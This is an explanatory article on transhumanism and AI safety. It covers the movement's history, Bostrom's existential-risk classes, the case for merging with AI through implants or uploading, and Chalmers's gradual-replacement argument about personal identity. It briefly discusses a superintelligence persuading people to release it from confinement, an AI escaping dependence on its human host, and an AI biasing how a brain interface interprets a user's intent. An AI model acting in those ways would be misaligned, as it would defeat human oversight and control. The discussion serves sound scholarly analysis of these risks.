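# Transhumanism and AI safety: merging with AI as a long-run goal, and the charge that it neglects present welfare

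## What transhumanism is and how it entered AI safety

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Many transhumanists hope that humans will eventually become posthumans, beings that are descended from or made out of humans but have far greater capacities than any present human. Artificial intelligence might provide the means to do this, but it might also kill everyone first. Around the year 2000, a small group of transhumanists began to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously and founded some of the first organisations devoted to it. Transhumanism and AI safety have been closely linked since then.

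A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that one might arrive suddenly, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better at it than any human could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and many transhumanists use "the Singularity" to mean the break in history that would follow it. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an example of how alignment could fail, in which someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

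Two more terms come from ethics. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the most important one. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk that opens Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), show how short the step is from one to the other. Anyone who wants to help as many people as possible, and who thinks that most people who will ever live have not been born yet, has a reason to work on the future. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold.)

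Transhumanists' practical aims vary widely. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, sorts them into "super" longevity, intelligence and wellbeing. He thinks wellbeing gets the least attention, partly because it is hard to measure, whereas years are easy to count and intelligence has a test, though a dubious one. Thomas is a critic of the movement and gives no count to support this impression, but it bears directly on the complaint that transhumanism neglects welfare. The philosopher David Pearce is at least one clear exception, as his whole programme is to abolish suffering by technical means.

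### Four things called merger

"Merging with AI" can mean relying closely on AI tools every day, with nothing entering the body. Thomas points out that people are already transhuman in this loose sense, because life expectancy has doubled in a few centuries and easy access to knowledge has changed how people live. In 1989 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, listed heavy use of telecommunications among the signs of a "transitional human", along with plastic surgery and frequent world travel. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) objects that nobody ever explained why a nose job and a lot of air travel bring a person closer to posthumanity. According to Thomas, Bostrom calls someone transhuman only if they have at least one capacity that significantly exceeds everything humans can do now. Reliance on a tool arguably fails that test, since the capacity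 belongs to the tool and the user can put it down.

A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes such implants. The brain stays in place and keeps thinking, so what the device can do depends largely on how much information it can carry, and in which direction.

Biological enhancement includes genetic engineering, embryo selection, and drugs for memory or concentration. When the aim is higher intelligence, people also call it intelligence amplification. Strictly speaking, it is not a form of merging, because it doesn't involve AI. It is part of the same discussions because its advocates want it for similar reasons. Some hope that smarter humans could keep up with AI or solve alignment in time. Thomas also finds that transhumanists who don't expect a leap in AI soon tend to see genetic methods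 and drugs as the realistic route.

Mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means copying the working structure of a brain into software. In Bostrom's description, someone first scans a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. They then reconstruct its network of neurons, combine it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. If it works, the mind exists as software, with its memory and personality, and can inhabit a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived.

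These kinds of merger require very different technology. In 2005 Bostrom wrote that embryo testing, cognitive drugs and closer human–computer interfaces already existed or would within a few decades, but he called uploading hypothetical. He also insisted that transhumanism does not depend on the radical technologies working out. Evidence about one kind of merger therefore doesn't automatically apply to another.

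### Surviving AI, or reaching something better

People want to merge with AI for two reasons. One is to survive it. If machines are about to far surpass human intelligence, the argument goes, humans should join them rather than wait at their mercy. Thomas describes transhumanists who see fusing minds with computers as the only hope of surviving an intelligence explosion, and both Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have made versions of the argument. The other reason is that merger would be a better condition for humans, whether or not AI threatens them. Beard and Torres cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to a world with no line between the biological and the mechanical. They also cite a 2003 paper in which Bostrom describes the core value of transhumanism as the opportunity to explore transhuman and posthuman ways of being.

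Someone can accept merging with AI as a safety strategy and reject it as an ideal, or the reverse. The strategy depends on timing, because an implant that arrives ten years after a hostile superintelligence protects nobody. Even an implant that arrives on time would need some way to protect people. The ideal has no such deadline. Someone could want humanity to upload itself in three hundred years, with the help of a well-aligned AI, after a long public argument about whether to do it. Slow progress in the laboratory therefore weakens the strategy but hardly affects the ideal. A convincing argument that an upload is only a copy of a dead person would remove much of the ideal's appeal without weakening the case for implants.

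### From Huxley to the Singularity Institute

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, named the movement in his essay *Transhumanism*, first published in 1957. He wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, and suggested the word for that belief. (Bostrom dates the word to a Huxley book of 1927, but the passage he quotes appears word for word in the 1957 essay, so the later date is safer.) The essay doesn't mention AI and hardly mentions machinery. Huxley wanted better education, less depressing towns and techniques of spiritual development. He also wanted a policy against population growth, because he thought "quality of people" mattered more than quantity. He wrote of "man remaining man", which fits poorly with hopes of becoming something other than human.

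Huxley saw feeding people and transforming the species as stages of one programme, and the suspicion that they compete came later. Poor people had learned from science that nobody need be underfed or chronically ill, and he welcomed the resulting unrest because he thought it would lay the physical foundations for everything else. He also counted the welfare of future generations among humanity's duties.

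The organised movement was more American and more libertarian. Max More, who had moved from Britain to California, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order" (order that nobody directs from above). He later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". According to the essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the Extropians were unique in combining radical technological optimism with libertarian politics. Bostrom thinks their most important product may have been a mailing list, which introduced many people to transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s.

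In *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, posted to fellow transhumanists on 2 February 1998, Bostrom introduced a body that he and Pearce had founded. The association aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline, and it promised in its mission statement to raise awareness of the benefits of enhancement technologies "but also the risks". Fairness became prominent a little later. James Hughes, who became the association's executive director, argued in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a "democratic transhumanism", in which governments regulate new technologies for safety and make sure that the benefits reach everybody, not just a wealthy or tech-savvy elite. In 2006 the libertarian and left-liberal wings fought over the association, which moved towards the centre-left. The Extropy Institute closed the same year, and in 2008 the association renamed itself Humanity+.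 Thomas still finds a right-leaning wing, often linked to Silicon Valley, alongside Hughes's progressive one.

A separate strand cared mostly about AI, and it started out in a hurry. In March 1999 a restricted mailing list opened for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", in the words of *LIST: Singularitarians*, the page that introduced it. Members were to discuss specific efforts and leave futuristic debate elsewhere. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first email on a broader list called SL4, for "Shock Level Four", went out on 6 February 2000; its subjects were transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. (Beard and Torres give 2005 for this, which looks like a slip.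 The institute turned its attention to the dangers of AI at about that time.)

The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence that its founders called "Friendly AI". A member of the SL4 circle recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that what Yudkowsky meant by this became clearer only over time. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the mission shifted from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. This greatly broadened the mission's potential support, since the original goal made sense mainly to people who wanted the Singularity, and the new one could appeal to anyone who wanted to survive.

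Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the worry a theory. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and he sorted such outcomes into four classes:

- bangs, in which intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster;
- crunches, in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity;
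- shrieks, in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable;
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses nearly everything of value.

Three of these four definitions mention posthumanity. On a literal reading, it would be an existential disaster if humans lived contentedly for a million years but never became anything else. The concept of existential risk therefore includes a transhumanist ideal, and a reader who doesn't share that ideal has no obvious reason to accept that part of the definition. However, Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth in his rough ranking of bangs, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which humans might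 be living. He thought it misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, but called this a subjective opinion.

Two passages in the paper differ on how much the people alive now matter. In one, Bostrom grants that wars and epidemics are tragic for those they strike, but calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", the phrase from which Beard and Torres took their title. In the other, he raises the possibility, without resolving it, that a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people currently alive. If so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years away would count as a major existential risk, because nearly everyone alive now would die first.

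### How the field outgrew its founders

In 2005 Bostrom established the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject a place in academia. According to Beard and Hobson, its early researchers belonged to a community that transhumanists had started because they feared that uncontrolled AI threatened both human survival and the utopia they hoped for. The community's makeup then changed as effective altruism brought money and recruits, and other researchers joined who had their own reasons for thinking extreme risks were important.

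Beard and Torres stress that effective altruism had no prior commitment to transhumanism. It began with global poverty, and its members compare causes by how neglected, tractable and important they are. Alignment scored well compared with nuclear security and climate change, largely because so few people were working on it. That reasoning doesn't depend on a posthuman future. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field as closely tied to transhumanism only from 2000 to 2012, and most alignment researchers today probably would not call themselves transhumanists. People don't have to be transhumanists to care about alignment, since even a parent who only wants her children to live ordinary human lives has reason enough to want AI systems aligned.

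Critics disagree about how much of the old outlook remains. Beard and Hobson see it in the field's heavy focus on hazards from technologies that many of its members also want to develop. Others judge the history more harshly, including the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, as well as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who treat transhumanism and longtermism as parts of one ideological bundle.

### From confidence to calls for a halt

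Transhumanists have never agreed about AI. Bostrom noted in 2005 that some thought a Singularity likely while others expected no sudden change, and Thomas describes a group who see AI as a tool that will extend human abilities without overtaking them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has led Humanity+, expects great benefits and thinks the risk of extinction is low. The effective accelerationists, whose best-known ally is the investor Marc Andreessen, want technology to advance as fast as possible and oppose restraining it for safety.

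Other people take the danger seriously and build the systems anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of catastrophe but also written that AI could bring many decades of medical progress in a few years. A few people, whom critics call successionists, would accept machines replacing humanity. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky, who helped found an institute to build a superintelligence, now wants the world to stop trying to build one.

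A person's transhumanism predicts little about their view of AI policy. Someone who wants to become posthuman has a reason to speed up AI development, since AI may supply the means and people alive now have limited time, but also a reason to stop it, since extinction would permanently end that hope. Which reason they find stronger depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they think a delay would reduce that likelihood.

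It remains disputed whether merging with AI is a sound long-run goal and whether pursuing it neglects the welfare of people alive today. Evidence on the first question comes from philosophical arguments about survival and identity, formal models of how humans and AI might fare together, and laboratory results on implants and brain emulation. Evidence on the second comes from arguments about how to weigh future lives against present ones, experiments on public attention, records of funding and research, and surveys of what people want.

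## The argument that merging would keep humans safe from AI

People who want humans to merge with AI for safety's sake usually make the case in a sentence or two, on a stage or in an interview. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is coming, and probably nobody can stop it.
2. Humans who stay as they are could neither control a superintelligence nor compete with it.
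3. A human who had merged with AI could.
4. The technology for merging can arrive in time.
5. So humans should merge with AI.

The argument also assumes that humanity has no safer option. Alignment researchers have objected to every part of it, including that assumption.

### What its supporters claim

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version in 2010. He could think of only four possibilities for humans in a world with superintelligent systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans would live apart from the machines, perhaps in a virtual world, and cut themselves off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority would mean sharing a world with systems that think enormously faster. Chalmers doubted that this could work and thought it would make human lives much less significant. It might be more bearable if the machines cared about human happiness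 above all else, but he still preferred integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves and live as the machines' peers. He expected that anyone who wanted to match the machines' speed would eventually have to give up the biological brain, so his version of merging ends in uploading.

Of the four outcomes Chalmers considered, only extinction is strictly a safety problem. He rejected isolation and inferiority mainly because they would be unattractive, so someone who would happily live a modest life beside a benevolent superintelligence has little reason to integrate. He also allowed that integration might come after superintelligence, perhaps because its designers had made it value enhancing humans. In that case, humans would already have been safe when they merged.

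Sam Altman's version is about rival species. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". If two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, he reasoned, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team whose members care about each other. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge, or the moment when something else surpasses humans, between 2025 and 2075. The alternative he saw was that humans would serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

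The comparison with species is weaker than it looks, because human drives come from evolution, whereas an AI's goals come from its training. An AI might well seek power as a means to some other goal, as many alignment researchers fear, but then the problem is that goal. Belonging to one species also hasn't stopped humans from fighting each other throughout history. Altman used "merge" very broadly, to cover both electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and it is hard to see how the friendship would protect anyone. He has since changed his emphasis. The Nation (2026) contrasts the old post with a newer statement in which he wrote of building tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

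Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors, traces his interest in brain interfaces to his growing concern about how fast AI was advancing. At Neuralink's public presentation in 2019, he spoke of reaching a kind of symbiosis with AI, and he has said that even a benign AI would leave unaided humans behind. He sees bandwidth as the main obstacle. In his view, people with phones are already partly machine, but they can only put out information as fast as they can type or talk. He thinks a fast enough connection could make AI an extension of a person's own will. Neuralink's official mission, which is more modest and doesn't mention AI, is to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs and later to unlock human potential.

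Ray Kurzweil barely makes a safety argument. According to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, he said in 2026 that he wanted "to merge the smartphone with the brain" because external devices slow people's access to AI. He added that the whole point of humans is to expand who they are. He would presumably still want people to merge with AI if it were harmless.

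### Merge Labs

In January 2026 Altman's old phrase became the name of a company, Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes it as a research lab that hopes, in the long run, to connect human minds with AI and so "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Altman co-founded it in a personal capacity with the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig.

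The company raised $252 million in its first round. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, which draws on interviews with the founders, lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, among the investors. Some reports say OpenAI invested the whole sum, but OpenAI's statement gives no amount, and The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* describes the exact size of OpenAI's investment as unknown.

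Most companies in the field put electrodes in or near the brain. Merge Labs says on its recruitment page that it wants to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". The founders told Core Memory that their first plan is to introduce proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. Today's electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and pick up only the neurons around them. Norman says that ultrasound can reach almost the whole brain and still resolve details a tenth of a millimetre across. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head. The founders wouldn't say how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumes they would use a gene therapy, but points out that no current one could spread widely enough through the brain.

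OpenAI doesn't mention protection from AI in its statement, and neither do the founders in their interviews. OpenAI wants a more natural way for people to use its products. Blania came to think that such a device was as important as human-level AI, because it would let people use AI to be more creative and understand more. Altman's argument about conflict between species is missing from the public case for the company he helped found, so the company's funding is poor evidence that investors believe the safety argument.

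### Whether humans have to compete at all

Altman argued that nobody can stop superintelligence because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. That may be true, but a safety strategy depends on whether "eventually" means 2030 or 2200. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), deny that it has to come soon. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that governments could agree to halt the work, since it depends on large concentrations of specialised chips that inspectors could find. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues instead that the necessary limits would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion, that humanity will probably gamble on building superintelligence, and that people will then need to fuse with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world.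 This disagreement is about politics, and it matters here because a thirty-year halt would remove most of the case for hurried merging.

Alignment research centers on whether ordinary humans could control a superintelligence, and much of the field assumes that they might. People don't need to be as clever as a system whose goals match their own, just as a patient doesn't need to compete with her surgeon. Researchers also hope to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check the work of stronger ones. Chalmers himself wrote at length about giving AI good values and observing early systems inside virtual worlds. He thought that confining a full superintelligence would almost certainly fail, because it could work out how to talk people into releasing it, but that the same precautions might gain time at earlier stages.

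Humans can be safe without merging if alignment works. If it fails, merging has to protect them from a system whose goals don't include their welfare. Supporters of merging have a good reply, that this leaves out a third case. AI systems might obey their owners perfectly while everyone else slowly loses influence, because companies and governments that hand decisions to AI outperform those that wait for people. A person who could think as fast as these systems, with the help of AI, would still have something to offer in such an economy and some bargaining power.

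This seems to be the strongest form of the safety argument, though the danger is then other people's AI, and the protection only works if most people can get it. People may also be pressured to merge. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Someone who has to accept a brain implant to stay employable gives up a choice that most people would consider basic.

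### Which would come first

Kurzweil's predicted dates are a problem for the argument that merging would protect humans from AI. According to International Business Times, he expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and humans to begin merging with machines around 2045. If he is right, humans will live with AI at least as capable as themselves for about sixteen years before merging can begin to protect them.

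Others disagree widely about when advanced AI will come. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that he saw roughly a 60 percent chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median expert's date for human-level AI at 2050, if it arrives this century. It defines human-level AI as outperforming nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Neither forecast is exactly about superintelligence, but they give a range of about two to twenty-four years.

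Enhancement is advancing at the pace of medical research. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) estimates that only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain–computer interface in clinical trials, at least 21 of them from Neuralink. *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reports that Neuralink is enrolling people in a study of whether its implant helps those with severe paralysis use computers. Selling implants to healthy people is much harder. Will Biederman, who developed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its first implants and now runs a rival company, told Infobae that such a device must be very safe and useful to justify the risks of neurosurgery.

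Devices that avoid surgery are at an earlier stage. Blania told Core Memory that Merge Labs' approach carries a lot of scientific risk and will probably take many years. Subsense, which Kurzweil now advises, wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a headset would control with magnetic coils. It is still testing parts of this on mice and hopes to start human trials in 2027 at the earliest.

In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) forecasts much faster progress, predicting that in a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thought. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a company that trains AI to turn brain signals into text without surgery and depends on this prediction being right. Even if the prediction is right, users would gain a convenient way to give instructions but would be no smarter.

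Much of the optimism about timing depends on switching between two kinds of merger. Headbands and better cursor control might arrive within a few years. But a merger that might make someone a match for a superintelligence would have to extend or replace large parts of the brain, and nobody has a credible date for that.

Supporters can reply that AI will speed up the work, and OpenAI plans to collaborate with Merge Labs on scientific AI models for this purpose. This is a reasonable hope, but an AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years would probably be nearly as capable as the AI that people want protection from. Humans would have to trust it to design the implant that was meant to remove the need for trust. If the slower forecasts of AI progress are right, there is more time, and a moderately powerful implant by 2050 seems quite possible. The question then is whether it would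 make humans safer.

### The slow half of a hybrid

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that connecting brains to computers would help less than people expect. A healthy person's retina can already transmit nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is adapted to interpreting them. People are limited by how quickly they can understand information, so sending in more data would do little unless someone also upgraded the neural machinery that interprets it.

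He adds that each brain develops its own way of representing a concept, so nobody could simply copy a thought into a brain from a computer or another brain. Something would have to translate it, and language already does this fairly well.

Musk's point about output withstands some of these objections, because people take in information faster than they can send it. Existing implants work on output. Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge* describes Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who in January 2024 became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Its threads read electrical signals in the area of his brain that controls movement, and he can move a cursor by thinking about it. The device sends his intentions to a computer and leaves his reasoning alone, so Vance overstates when he writes of AI "fused right into his brain". The gain for Arbaugh is enormous, but a healthy person can already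 speak to an AI at about 150 words per minute, and the usual difficulty is knowing what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

A more ambitious implant might add thinking capacity, so that the person understood more. It would have to do the work of brain tissue, and the more of that work it did, the closer the person would come to Chalmers's final stage, in which the biological brain is gone. That stage would also remove the bottleneck, but by then the strategy would have become uploading.

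### Joining a system that wants something else

Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, observed that Altman "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Connecting a brain to an AI system doesn't change the system's goals. A link to a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival gives it a new way to reach people, while a superintelligence with good goals had them before anyone connected to it, so the link isn't what makes it safe.

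Supporters might answer that a close enough connection would give the human and the AI a common interest, because an AI that depended on a human brain would have a reason to keep it alive. But parasites depend on their hosts and still harm them. An AI that needs a person to be alive doesn't necessarily need her to be free or happy, and a capable one could look for a way to stop needing her.

The link is also a route for attack. Signals from the brain are faint and ambiguous, so OpenAI expects interfaces to rely on "AI operating systems" that interpret what the user intends. That puts an AI between a person's wishes and her actions, where a hacker, the manufacturer or the AI itself could bias the interpretation. Devices that write to the brain could do more harm. Subsense wants to stimulate neurons in chosen regions, and Shapiro told Core Memory that ultrasound might also modulate activity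 inside the brain. Such a device could, in principle, alter someone's mood or wishes directly, and she might believe she had changed her own mind.

Altman's own post contains a warning about merging. He wrote that the merge had begun with phones and social media feeds, and that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms' influence on what he did. If that was already a merger, it had reduced his control over his own behavior.

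Engineers can defend an implant against ordinary attackers by building it only to read, processing its signals on the device, and adding a physical switch. These measures would probably make a medical implant acceptably secure, but they also rule out much of the enhancement that the safety argument needs, because a device that never writes to the brain can't make anyone think better. They may also matter little against a superintelligence. As Chalmers argued, a superintelligence that can talk to people could persuade them without touching their neurons. So for someone who already talks to such a system every day, an implant may add less danger than it first appears to, but it doesn't protect her from the system.

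### A person who does one percent of the thinking

If a woman has a safe, fast link to an AI that does 99 percent of the thinking in whatever they do together, is she a superintelligent human or a small part of a machine?

Her speed is easy to work out. Let *h* be the share of the steps that have to pass through her brain, and suppose that the AI does the rest *s* times faster than she could. If the steps happen one after another, the pair works faster than she would alone by a factor of

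1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* at 0.01 and an AI a thousand times faster than she is, the pair is about 91 times faster than she was alone. With an AI a million times faster, the pair is about 100 times faster, which is the limit, because her one percent of the work still takes as long as it did before. The AI alone would be about 11 times faster than the pair in the first case and 10,000 times faster in the second.

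If a person merged with an AI has to compete with systems that have no human in them, she is under constant pressure to do less. If she takes part in only one step in ten thousand, the combined system can run at up to 10,000 times her old speed, but she takes part in almost none of its work. She could instead let the AI run ahead while she reviews its work in parallel. That avoids the delay, but the AI often acts before she has checked its work.

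Speed doesn't determine whether the human or the AI makes the decisions. The owner of a company with a hundred employees may do one percent of the work and still control it. Musk sees the brain similarly, with a large, intelligent cortex that mostly serves the older limbic system, which handles emotion and drives. AI would be a third layer that serves both. The analogy is good because it shows that a less intelligent part can direct a more intelligent one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, and animals whose cortex ignored hunger and fear left few descendants. An AI layer would have no such history, so someone would have to train it to serve, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that in a system far more intelligent than its trainers.

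Bashkansky's description of a working morning in 2027 suggests how a user might lose some control. The user looks at some plots and feels confused by their labels. Every ten seconds, a model combines these vague thoughts with its predictions of what a person like her might say, and sends a written instruction to an AI agent. When she wonders briefly whether a mathematical technique might be useful, the agent starts work on it. Later, while making coffee, she thinks of a lunch appointment, and the agent updates a chart she could show there, though she didn't ask for it. Bashkansky presents this as a joyful extension of the person, and it does sound convenient, but over a day many of "her" decisions would be a model's guesses that she never got round to rejecting.

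For the woman's values to govern the pair, several things would have to be true:

- The AI brings her the decisions that she would care about, which means that it can tell which ones those are.
- It describes them honestly, including the options that it has dropped.
- She can judge its proposals, so checking an answer has to be much easier than finding it.
- When she says no, the AI stops, even if stopping is costly.
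- The link leaves her values alone, or changes them only in ways that she would have accepted beforehand.

All but the third are requirements on how the AI and its link behave, and the third is a familiar problem in alignment research, where people study how humans can supervise systems that know more than they do. An AI with no connection to anyone's brain would have to meet nearly the same requirements. The claim that a merged human could control a superintelligence therefore assumes that someone has already solved most of alignment. An interface might still help alignment researchers a little, though this is a much weaker claim than Musk's. Brain signals could show faster than words, and perhaps more truthfully, when a person dislikes what an AI is doing.

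### Making smarter humans first

Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear superintelligence more than almost anyone, want the world to stop building it and use the time to make some humans more intelligent, by biological means, so that those people can solve alignment. They believe that the first serious failure could kill everyone. Researchers couldn't learn from such a failure, so they need to know in advance whether a plan will work. Yudkowsky and Soares think present researchers are too ready to believe in plans that won't work, and they hope that much smarter people would notice the flaws.

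Someone can consistently support enhancing human intelligence to solve alignment during a halt in AI development and still reject implants. A woman with a better memory and quicker reasoning still has human desires, and people have long experience of where those lead. No second system with unknown goals takes part in her thinking. Her task is also easier, because the alignment problem stays the same size during a halt, whereas a hybrid competing with AI has to keep up with something that improves every year. A few thousand such people might be enough, so billions wouldn't need surgery. An implant that improved memory without involving an AI would also fit the plan, if it worked. The objection is to giving an AI most of the thinking, and to spending scarce time on implants that only help people control a computer faster.

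The plan has serious difficulties. If parents selected an embryo for intelligence in 2027, the child would be a 25-year-old researcher in 2052, two years after even the slow forecast's date for human-level AI. Methods that work on adults would be quicker, but they are speculative. So the plan depends on a long halt in AI development, which governments may not agree to.

Greater intelligence would also help people who want to build superintelligence. Enhanced people might not choose the safer work, and the founders of today's AI companies are already intelligent. Yudkowsky himself once set out to build a superintelligence. His supporters could answer that he later saw his mistake by thinking harder, which is the ability they want to enhance. That is fair, but he had years to do so, and enhanced people racing to build superintelligence might not have that long.

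### Uploading people before building anything else

Chalmers's first maxim for handling an intelligence explosion was to build human-based AI first, if possible, by enhancing brains or emulating them. Such systems would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. Human values have many faults, but he thought we at least understand those faults. This approach might also let existing people survive into the new world, although that depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original.

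Emulation appeals to some people who consider implants useless, because it might provide superhuman speed without handing the thinking to something else. A person with an AI implant might do only one percent of the combined thinking, but all of an uploaded mind's thinking descends from a human being and runs at the speed of the hardware. A team of alignment researchers running a thousand times faster than normal would do a thousand years of work in one calendar year.

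Bostrom weighs the strategy later in *Superintelligence*. People would understand emulations better than an artificial design, and emulations might start with human motives. However, researchers trying to copy the brain may learn enough to build an AI inspired by it before they can copy any particular person. That AI would have some of the brain's abilities but none of the person's values, which is arguably worse than an ordinary AI designed with safety in mind. Even if emulation succeeded, humanity would face a second transition, because the emulations would still have to decide whether to build a superintelligence that isn't based on humans. Emulations at AI companies could work on that a thousand times faster too.

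Chalmers noted that emulations might also come to care more about other emulations than about biological humans, and that the gap would widen if designers made many copies of one person or later changed a copy's values. A government that owned a million obedient copies of one loyal engineer would have solved a kind of alignment problem, but few other people would welcome the result.

Chalmers doubted that anyone could choose whether emulation or other AI came first. He thought it entirely possible that AI not based on humans would arrive first, and unrealistic to deter all research on it. AI companies have since spent vastly more on AI than anyone has spent on emulation, so anyone who wants emulation first now also has to want a halt to AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

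The safety case depends on how accurate the copy is. Small brain injuries can take away a person's patience or concern for others while leaving speech and memory intact. An emulation with a similar defect would sound like the original person in ordinary conversation but would be, in effect, a misaligned AI. Unlike people who build AI from scratch, its makers could compare it with the original person, or ask people who knew her to judge the likeness. They could do this for years with the emulation running at normal speed before letting it run any faster.

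## Whether merging preserves people or replaces them

Even if an emulation is accurate in every detail, and has the original woman's memories, patience and concern for others, the woman herself might still be dead. Merging protects people only if the being that comes out is the person who went in, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

The question is hard partly because "same" has two meanings. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains them with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, whereas a white ball painted red is still one and the same ball. Philosophers call the first relation qualitative identity and the second numerical identity. People who wonder whether they will survive are asking about numerical identity. A person can change a great deal and still be alive, but an exact replica doesn't keep her alive if it is somebody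 else.

This problem arises with uploading and with implants that take over the functions of brain tissue. Present implants don't raise it, because they add a device to a brain that keeps working.

### One percent a month

The usual argument that uploading could preserve a person relies on the process being gradual. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on superintelligence, Chalmers (2014) imagines a tiny device that attaches itself to one neuron and learns to imitate it. Once the imitation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, and the neighbouring neurons carry on as before. The device then moves on to the next neuron.

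Chalmers applies the idea to a man called Dave, who has one percent of his brain replaced each month. Let Dave₀ be Dave before the treatment and Daveₙ the man after *n* months, so that Dave₁₀₀ has no biological brain left. The argument is short:

1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave, because whenever *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, *a* is *c*.
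3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion seems to have to explain when Dave stopped existing. If the answer is month 51, Chalmers can ask which part of the one percent replaced that month ended his existence, and then which part of that part. Eventually a single neuron has to make the difference between life and death. But neurons die in everybody's brain, and nobody thinks losing one is fatal.

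Arguments of this kind can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Dave might likewise be fully himself at first, partly himself around month 50 and gone by the end, with no moment at which he died. Chalmers answers that survival by degrees is hard to accept, and that there is no clear reason to think Dave is slowly dying. The matter in every brain changes over the years, and people don't regard that as a slow death.

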